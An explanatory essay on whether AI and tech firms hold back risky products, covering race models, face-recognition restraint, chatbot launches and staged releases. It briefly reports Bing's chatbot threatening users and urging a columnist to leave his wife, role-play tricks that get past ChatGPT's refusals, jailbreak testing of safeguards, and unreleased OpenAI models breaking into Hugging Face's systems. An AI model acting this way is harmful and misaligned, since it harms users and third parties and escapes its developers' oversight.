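Punishing every firm that takes risks would help in the middle range but do harm in the lowest range by discouraging useful innovation. Because a regulator may not know early on which range a technology is in, Han and colleagues let firms choose whether to pledge to develop safely. If two firms make this agreement and one breaks it, the other firm or an outside institution penalizes the violator by slowing it down. A firm that refuses to pledge faces no penalty, but firms willing to pledge will not develop safely when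 competing against it.

In the simulations, firms that are honest about taking risks prevail when the danger is low. When the danger is moderate, the pledge produces more safe development than punishment alone. Firms that pledge and then cheat survive when punishing them hurts the punisher as much as it hurts them. The commitments are voluntary only at the start, since a firm that breaks one can be punished. Cheating is also easy to detect in the model, which is often not the case in practice.

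Whether a low risk of disaster is worth taking depends heavily on who would be hurt. A 30 percent chance of disaster may be a reasonable gamble for a firm that would lose only its own investment. If the disaster also injured bystanders, risk-taking could make the firms richer and everyone else much worse off. Han and colleagues leave out harm to bystanders, so their argument against over-regulation applies best to technologies that mainly endanger their developers.

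### An experiment with a small race

Han later tested a similar race on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company competing with one other participant. In every round both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a small payment each round, in units worth two pence:

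| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, or each got 50 if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

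Participants chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who disliked gambling would behave differently from those who enjoyed it. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

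Participants may have taken the danger into account and still chosen some unsafe moves. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe move in nine rounds wins outright. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, one unsafe move carries only a 10 percent risk. The player can then expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players always play safe and about 12 if the player chooses unsafe development in every round. A few unsafe moves were therefore sensible, but participants made far more.

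The paper's title reports that players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts that weak teams gamble, but the experiment's evidence for this is fragile. The researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed. It applied when both players had just chosen safe development, and it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, perhaps because unsafe moves had put them ahead.

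The design also leaves out the shared danger that Fudenberg and Koh's argument for restraint depends on. A setback hurt only the winner, so holding back protected nobody else, and players who expected to lose had nothing to fear from one. Participants played for a few pounds, and each decided alone, without the engineers, investors or lawyers who influence a company's decisions.

The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just done so. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. The association may not be entirely causal, because each move also reflects what happened earlier in the race. But it fits the idea that people match their competitors, and Fernández Domingos and Han showed every participant their rival's last move. Seeing a rival's choices could therefore lead people to rush as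 easily as to hold back, depending on how the rival began.

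## What happened when one company held back alone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with its rival gains nothing by slowing down alone. Several technology companies have held back alone anyway. Other firms carried on, which fits the model. The companies that had held back reacted in different ways, and much of the difference was due to how much money was at stake.

### A face search that Google did not release

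By 2011 Google had software that could recognise faces. Its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a university audience that the software could identify the people in a photo of a room. According to the Star Tribune, it had a 50 percent chance of recognising anyone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online. Google planned to add face recognition to Goggles, a phone app that recognised buildings and paintings. Free Article Hub (2011) explains that people would have added their own portraits to the database, so the planned product was less intrusive than the technology allowed.

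On 31 May 2011 Schmidt announced that Google had built face recognition technology and withheld it. He said people could use it in a "very bad way as well as a very good way". Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quoted the remark and advised readers to judge Google by its actions. Two weeks earlier Schmidt had given more self-interested reasons. One was legal uncertainty, particularly in Europe. Another was that popularising the technology might provoke governments into passing broad laws with unintended consequences, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011), a news item from an association of privacy professionals. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* notes that Google was also being criticised for its own privacy record.

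Facebook built a similar tool and did not release it either. In 2021 its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the ability to identify someone at a dinner party "hugely controversial" and said the public needed to debate it, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*. Both companies used face recognition in less intrusive ways, such as suggesting which friends appeared in a photograph.

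Schmidt did not expect the restraint to spread. "Some company is going to cross that line," he said in London (The Register, *Schmidt*, 2011). Five years later, a Russian app let people identify a stranger on a bus from a photograph, and men were using it to track women (Fortune, 2016). In 2017 Clearview AI, a New York start-up, began selling face searches to American police. It had copied more than three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other sites by the time the public heard of it in January 2020. PimEyes, a website founded in Poland in 2017, offers face searches to anyone.

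Naming strangers was Clearview's whole business, whereas for Google it was one feature of a free app. Clearview attracted major investors only after it decided to sell to the police, according to DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement* quotes one early backer, David Scalzo, who accepted that the technology might lead to "a dystopian future or something" but argued that nobody could ban it.

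Google held back a tool for identifying strangers even though Schmidt expected a rival to release one. In *'Too dangerous'*, Allyn (2023) found that Google and Facebook's parent, Meta, were still holding back in October 2023, although analysts thought competition would eventually change their minds. Google lost little by holding back, since it made its money from advertising and the tool would have brought lawsuits.

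The restraint probably did reduce harm, because a face search built into Google's own products would have reached far more people than PimEyes, which had about 12 staff in 2023. But Google and Facebook withheld the tool without securing the photographs. Their letters demanding that Clearview stop copying pictures came only in February 2020, after the press had exposed the company. Clearview's database now holds more than 70 billion images.

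### Police face recognition after June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Critics had long warned that face recognition made more mistakes with darker skin and could lead to wrongful arrests. Three companies made promises within four days of one another:

| | Promise in June 2020 | Duration | Later history |
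|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering "general purpose" face recognition | No end date | Signed a British contract in 2023 that includes face matching |
| Amazon | To stop police use of its face recognition | One year | Extended the pause until further notice in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Not to sell face recognition to police | Until a national law exists | Congress had passed no such law by October 2023 |

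IBM told Congress that it opposed using face recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Amazon stopped police from using its product, Rekognition, for one year. Its statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, said it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. Amazon still let groups searching for missing children and trafficking victims use Rekognition. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company did not say why it was acting then. The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties organisation, had been campaigning against Amazon's sales to police for two years.

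Microsoft gave up even less. Its president, Brad Smith, said it had not been selling the technology to police, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. Police sales also mattered little to Amazon, which took in $386 billion in 2020. Government customers mattered a great deal to specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia, which kept selling. Clearview also kept selling, at about a tenth of its competitors' prices.

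The promises have lasted longer than one might expect, partly because they were narrow. When Amazon extended its pause, it again gave no reason, and the law it had hoped for had not appeared. In January 2024 journalists noticed a government disclosure that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon replied that it was "false" to suggest it had relaxed the pause, which covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. It added that Rekognition has many other functions, in a statement printed in WinBuzzer's *FBI Adopts Amazon Rekognition for Image Analysis in Project Tyr* (2024). That promise is narrower than the one in the 2020 announcement, which simply referred to police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology. Microsoft went further in May 2024 and barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.

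IBM's promise to stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition is the hardest to judge. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear* reports that IBM has a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office covering border controls, passports and police investigations. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* treats the contract as a return to the market. CDP Institute's *IBM to resume facial recognition* reports IBM's reply that the contract was consistent with its promise because the system would not be used for public surveillance. Critics said that comparing one face with a whole database was exactly what IBM had given up. Nobody had defined "general purpose", so IBM could take the contract without clearly breaking its word.

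These promises did little to reduce wrongful arrests, because police could buy the same service elsewhere. Police ran more than a million Clearview searches in 2022. In March 2026 newspapers reported that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had arrested a Tennessee woman for bank fraud after a false match from Clearview, though she had never been to the state.

### Chatbots before and after ChatGPT

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but would not let outsiders try it, citing safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and began letting small groups of Americans use restricted versions of it in August 2022. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company had no written policy on such decisions until more than a year after training the model. It later said it had not wanted to speed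 up progress in AI capabilities.

Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to Americans in August 2022, so Allyn slightly oversimplifies in describing the big companies as keeping their chatbots secret until OpenAI released one. That November, Meta also put Galactica, a model for scientific writing, online, but withdrew the demonstration after three days because of complaints about convincing nonsense. Neither attracted an audience like that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released for free on 30 November 2022 and which had a million users within five days. OpenAI, which had held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for months in 2019, warned that ChatGPT could give wrong answers that sounded plausible. Users soon discovered that they could get around its refusals by asking it to play a role.

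Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot got figures wrong in its launch demonstration. In long conversations it produced threats against users, a declaration of love to a newspaper columnist, and advice that he leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Anthropic began selling Claude on 14 March, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later.

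Google had therefore waited three years and then changed course in less than ten weeks. Search advertising brought in $162 billion of Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and people who asked a chatbot their questions might stop using a search engine. Google's executives told staff that December that mistakes would hurt its reputation more than a start-up's. That was a good commercial reason to wait while nobody else had a popular chatbot, but once ChatGPT threatened search itself, waiting looked like the bigger risk. Clearview never threatened Google's search business. Face search also has more obvious victims and more legal risk than chatbots, so money may not be the whole explanation, but it is the simplest reason why Google kept holding back on face search and stopped holding back on chatbots.

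Anthropic gave up a chance to release the first popular chatbot, though nobody knows whether Claude would have become one. The delay didn't keep the company out of the market. Anthropic said it changed its mind because the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. If the aim was to avoid starting a race, holding Claude back could achieve little once the race had begun.

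### Why organisations usually abandon AI systems

Famous decisions to hold back may give a misleading idea of why AI products disappear. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, played a part in 81 cases. But 77 of the systems were already in use, and in about half the cases users, campaigners, experts or journalists had objected. Most of these organisations were reacting to criticism, as Amazon did, and few had foreseen the harm and stopped beforehand.

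The two researchers also surveyed people who work on AI systems. The 28 respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five more that the respondents thought should have been abandoned. Problems in development, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14 of these 17 cases, and shortages of money, time or expertise in nine. Ethical concerns played a part in only three.

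Neither sample is representative. The database collects scandals, while the survey is tiny and recruited through professional networks. Still, many of the systems in the survey never reached the public, mostly for ordinary reasons. A company that later describes a cancelled project as an act of caution should have to show some evidence for it. An organization can also give an ordinary reason for a withdrawal made out of caution. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, objected that it spread misinformation, but when Stanford took it down, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running.

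Abandoned systems often return. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many cases for this reason, including Uber's self-driving cars, which stopped in Tempe but later ran in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which makes software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis and kept the rest. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to try again, for instance when they had more time or staff.

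### Restraint that lasted longer

AI Impacts studied restraint in geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials. That restraint has lasted for decades, but most of the people responsible did not work for companies. Spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but medical ethics and review boards hindered this.

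AI Impacts concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost its standing with doctors and its chance of approval. These norms applied to every competitor, so no company could profit much by ignoring them. By contrast, Google's refusal to sell face searches did not restrict Clearview.

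Norms that aren't backed by rules can collapse quickly. Geoengineering research was nearly taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke that norm, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. ChatGPT had a similar effect on companies' restraint in releasing chatbots.

Preventing a technology's use also slows its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as engineers built more of them, but after about 1970 there were fewer new plants to learn from. Google's restraint did not slow development in this way. It withheld its chatbots, but in 2017 it had published the design behind them, the transformer, and OpenAI built its models on that design.

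AI Impacts also points out that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, which makes them cautious. At a company, the executives who decide whether a product is safe enough also answer for its sales, which pushes them toward releasing it.

The organisation describes some of these lessons as very speculative, and it doesn't assume restraint is good. It thinks opposition to nuclear power has caused thousands of deaths a year in some countries, and that faster vaccine trials could have saved many thousands more lives.

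### What the delays bought

The argument against holding back alone is that someone else, perhaps someone less careful, will sell the product anyway. Clearview fits that description. Its website listed an address that did not exist, and when a police officer ran a reporter's picture through its app, the company contacted the officer to ask whether the officer was talking to the press. The argument is strongest for the promises of June 2020, because police already had other suppliers. It is weaker when nobody is selling a substitute yet, because a delay then gives other people time to prepare.

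Face search arrived five or six years after Schmidt's announcement. Google's restraint can't explain the whole delay, because a system that recognised people half the time needed improvement anyway. European legislators passed a stricter data protection law in that time, which took effect in 2018, and regulators have since fined Clearview under it. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, thinks that enforcement has gone badly so far, but Clearview no longer sells in the European Union or Britain. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company is still fighting its British fine and argues that an order to delete data could end its business.

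The delay had less effect on American law. Oakland banned its city agencies from using face recognition in July 2019, according to the privacy group EPIC, and Maine restricted most government use in 2021, but Congress did not act. The law that has constrained Clearview most in the United States is an Illinois statute from 2008, three years before Google's decision. The ACLU used it to sue Clearview, which agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies.

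Delay can also make a danger worse. Between 2011 and 2017 people put billions more photographs online, and each one made a face search more powerful. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that Clearview has since built a prototype that would extend a search to a person's background and associates.

Chatbot developers spent the time mainly on better training. Researchers learned to use people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful and less offensive. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was producing racist abuse within a day of its release in 2016, and ChatGPT was much harder to manipulate into such behavior. But after years of private testing, chatbots still stated falsehoods confidently, and Microsoft learned only from public use how badly long conversations could go. Hardly anyone outside the industry had used a capable chatbot,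 so schools and publishers had no reason to prepare for one. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

A company can use a delay to improve its own product, but it can't make anyone else act in that time. Amazon told Congress what it wanted done during its one-year pause, but Congress passed no legislation. In 2023, while Amazon was still holding back, American police ran about twice as many facial recognition searches through Clearview as in 2022.

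## What does staged release achieve?

A company that withholds a product avoids most of the harm but learns little about how people would use it. In a staged release, a company tries to learn from use while the product can still hurt only a few people.

### How the steps work

In a staged release, a company starts with a small group of users or a weaker version of the product. It watches for accidents and abuse, invites outsiders to look for faults, and fixes the problems found before deciding whether to move to the next stage. A good plan states beforehand what result would stop the release, because a company that has prepared a launch for months will be inclined to read an ambiguous result as a pass. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that stages have no standard length and that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

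Developers can stage a release by size, releasing a small model before a large one, or by user, giving selected organisations access before the public. Robotaxi companies stage theirs by place, opening one district or city at a time. A developer can also stage a release by function, selling a model to everyone but reserving its most dangerous abilities for approved users.

A small first stage can easily miss rare problems. If 10,000 conversations with a chatbot produce no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule. At a million conversations a day, that would mean 300 harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that the first users behave like later ones, which is unlikely if the company chose them for being trustworthy.

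The company must also be able to reverse a release. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did for all customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day the government's export order arrived. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can copy them, run the model unobserved and retrain it to drop its refusals. The developer cannot retrieve those copies. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

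The developer usually picks the first users and judges the results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because auditors the developer invites may fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page or more of coherent text, although it often took several tries. The company released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people might use the larger versions to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. The company called the decision an experiment and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway.

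| Release in 2019 | Parameters (a measure of size) | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Larger versions were too open to misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI seems to have worked out its staged release plan as it went along. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review describes the staged release as a revision that came in May. But *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report written mostly by OpenAI staff, presents staged release as the approach from the start.

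Between stages, four research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements that took a long time to negotiate. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. They later asked people to score text from three versions out of ten, and the scores rose with model size, from 6.07 to 6.72 to 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

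OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text. In August it had said that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate to be useful. OpenAI released the model even though the work on propaganda and detection both gave reasons for caution. It had said that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plan, but it never specified how much misuse or which findings, so nobody can say what would have stopped the release.

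OpenAI's staff also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and no working code. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this talk to press coverage of the February announcement, which means the warning itself had drawn the interest of some potential misusers. They admit that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2.

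Meanwhile, others were building their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, reproduced the model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two researchers at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that it could be done, so a model similar to the largest GPT-2 was public more than two months before OpenAI released its own. By November other developers had released even larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

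OpenAI's example had some influence. Hugging Face, a company that builds language tools, decided not to release some of its models, and the developers of GROVER, a system that generated fake news for research, released it in steps. But OpenAI largely couldn't find out how close other groups were to copying its model, so it chose the length of each stage without knowing how much time it had.

Critics attacked the decision from the first day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academics in the field disapproved, and that some thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI was keeping it secret to get media attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it took no side on whether to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient, an online magazine, published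 both an appeal for the full model and a defence of the decision, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

The lack of visible harm doesn't settle the argument, since GPT-2 may simply have been too unreliable to be worth misusing.

### Waymo and Cruise

Robotaxis are a better test of staging, because a car that drives badly hurts people investigators can identify. Waymo began driving members of the public around Phoenix in 2017, with a safety driver in the car. It waited until October 2020 to open a service there with nobody at the wheel. In San Francisco, it started driverless rides in 2022 with its own employees as passengers.

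Cruise moved faster, offering driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022. That June it began charging for rides at night in part of the city. By the end of the year it had also started in Phoenix and Austin, and in 2023 it was preparing to enter several more cities.

Waymo and Cruise released their self-driving cars in stages partly because the law required it. They needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to run the cars and from its Public Utilities Commission to charge fares. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but Waymo kept a waiting list there until June 2024. Those ten months are the most plausible example of voluntary restraint, though Waymo may also have been short of cars. Within days of the commission's decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the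 company had to halve its fleet at the Department of Motor Vehicles' request.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the accident. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

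Waymo's slower pace alone does not explain why it won. It had started years earlier and driven many more miles than Cruise, and an accident that began with a human driver's mistake could have happened to either company. The clearer difference is how the two companies handled bad news. After two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023, the company changed its software and filed a recall. Cruise did not plainly tell its regulators that its car had dragged someone, so they could not judge whether the company was ready for its next step.

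### Mythos, from 50 partners to a permanent tier

Anthropic divided its release of Mythos first by user and then by function. On 7 April 2026 (Willison, 2026), it opened Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Claude Project Glasswing*), so it was paying for much of this first stage itself.

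On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Finding flaws protects people only once someone repairs them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck, but does not report how many have been repaired.

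The same announcement said that a general release would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the safeguards must have been further along than the announcement implied. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. The decision to release may well have been sound, but an outsider who read both announcements could not tell which result had led to it.

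Fable 5's return on 1 July, after the export order, followed a more explicit test. Anthropic retrained the filter that screens requests, and the Commerce Department's testing office verified that it blocked the disputed technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, according to Techopedia. This outside check took place before the model's return only because the government had forced it off the market.

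Fable and Mythos have been two forms of one model ever since. When Fable 5 launched, it passed sensitive questions about computer security to an older and weaker model, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Mythos has fewer of these restrictions. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the current version through verification programmes, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, about a third of what the first partners paid. Each stage of release has given more people access, but Anthropic has announced no date for giving everyone the full model, so the most dangerous functions remain restricted with no planned end.

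### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, which began on 26 June at the administration's request, was much smaller and shorter. Twenty partners got access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack, and OpenAI gave their names to the government. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards would block or delay legitimate work. Trusted partners are well placed to test this, but their use reveals little about what criminals would try. To investigate criminal misuse, OpenAI relied on hired testers and on automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

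OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any test result that would have postponed the general launch. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, wrote on the first day that the company seemed to expect the preview to last a couple of weeks, and the public launch came after 13 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, so the next step probably depended more on the government than on any test result.

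By September OpenAI was also dividing its releases by function. It said its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability that GPT-5.6 had stayed below. It still planned to release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the model's strongest cyberattack abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

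### Holding back a method

Companies can also stage the release of knowledge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

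The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December affect cryptography in use, so the companies told the US government first and gave the public no details. During this delay, organisations can switch to newer standards that are already available and don't have these weaknesses. Google's decision on face search gave other people nothing specific to do. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, though they originally expected it to take several more years.

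Nobody knows how long the secret will last. Two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, so a third could too, and anyone searching now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They have not said whether or when they will publish the methods.

### Did the stages last longer than the lead?

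A stage protects the public best while nobody else offers the same thing without limits. The four AI cases differ widely on this point.

| Case | Restricted period | What others had by then |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nearly nine months | A similar model was public after about six months |
| Mythos | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 came close on some hacking tests after 16 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Mythos Preview already matched it on one hacking test |
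| Cryptographic methods | Continuing | Two companies had found the weaknesses separately |

The figure for GPT-5.5 needs careful interpretation. OpenAI announced the model on 23 April, according to Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026). In May, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared it with a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. The two models were almost level on the longest of the institute's shorter exercises.

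Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was therefore short, and on some tasks may have lasted only about two weeks. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. One rival's early arrival doesn't contradict that prediction, and the date when many companies catch up may matter more to defenders, because OpenAI puts safeguards on its models, while a company that publishes its weights cannot enforce any. If the leading developers all restrict the same functions, one of them catching up does less damage than it appears from the table.

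Defenders also need time, and nobody has shown that nine weeks was enough. The partners could find flaws faster than anyone could repair them, so the number of known but unrepaired flaws may well have been growing when Fable 5 went on sale.

### Is it publicity?

The suspicion that developers restrict a model to make it look powerful began with GPT-2, which is also the case that best supports it. The announcement got enormous attention, the predicted wave of fake text did not appear during the nine months of staged release, and critics had little chance to check the danger themselves while OpenAI withheld the larger versions.

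The suspicion is weaker for Mythos because an independent body tested the model. The institute's results show that Anthropic hadn't made up the ability, though they don't prove that Mythos could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated networks were small and had no active defences. Anthropic also gave up sales for nine weeks and paid for much of the partners' use.

None of this rules out a commercial motive. Through the restricted launch, Anthropic gave some of the world's largest companies access to its newest model months before it filed to sell shares. Axios describes both developers as trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. Having a model that is too dangerous to sell freely helps with both. A restricted launch can protect people whether the motive is publicity or caution. The motive matters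 more for predicting what the company will do once restraint no longer brings good publicity.

### The model inside the company

The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that staged release only controls what outsiders can do with a model. The developer's own staff and software may use it for months before the first stage begins. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far stronger than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

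Most of these sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But at least one incident supports what they say. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that had followed OpenAI's example of caution in 2019. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The models had not been released, according to Mills, so no release schedule would have protected Hugging Face.

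Keeping a model internal can even remove some checks on it. A public launch usually brings a published report on the model's tests, and afterwards thousands of strangers look for faults. An internal model gets neither, although its developer can still use it to do research and build stronger models. An unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so sole access to such a model could be a large advantage.

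Some of Mills's sources nevertheless favour keeping the strongest models inside the leading companies and selling only products built with them. That would make theft and casual misuse harder, but it would leave the riskiest decisions to the people with the most to gain from them.

The companies accept part of the criticism. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In their statement on cryptography, the two companies also promised stronger safeguards to keep their internal models from helping to develop new attacks. A developer could go further and stage its internal use too, for instance by giving a new model to a few closely watched researchers before connecting it to the internet, though outsiders would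 still need a way to find out whether it had.

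## When rivals agreed to hold back together, did it last?

Companies unwilling to hold back alone can agree with rivals to hold back together, but usually no court will enforce the agreement. Five such agreements are documented well enough to compare. Carmakers made three, vaccine companies one and biologists one. In some, members promised little more than they would have done anyway, so an agreement that lasted didn't necessarily achieve much.

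### Detroit's promise to stop racing

In the mid-1950s American carmakers competed on engine power. By the time Plymouth announced a 200-horsepower engine to match Ford's 202, motorists' groups were asking for restraint and state legislators were discussing devices to limit every car's speed, according to Time's *The Horsepower Race*. The companies also paid for stock-car racing teams because they knew speed sold cars, according to Jalopnik's *How The 1957 Racing Ban Killed American Factory Race Teams Overnight*. In June 1955 a crash at the Le Mans race in France killed about 80 people, most of them spectators.

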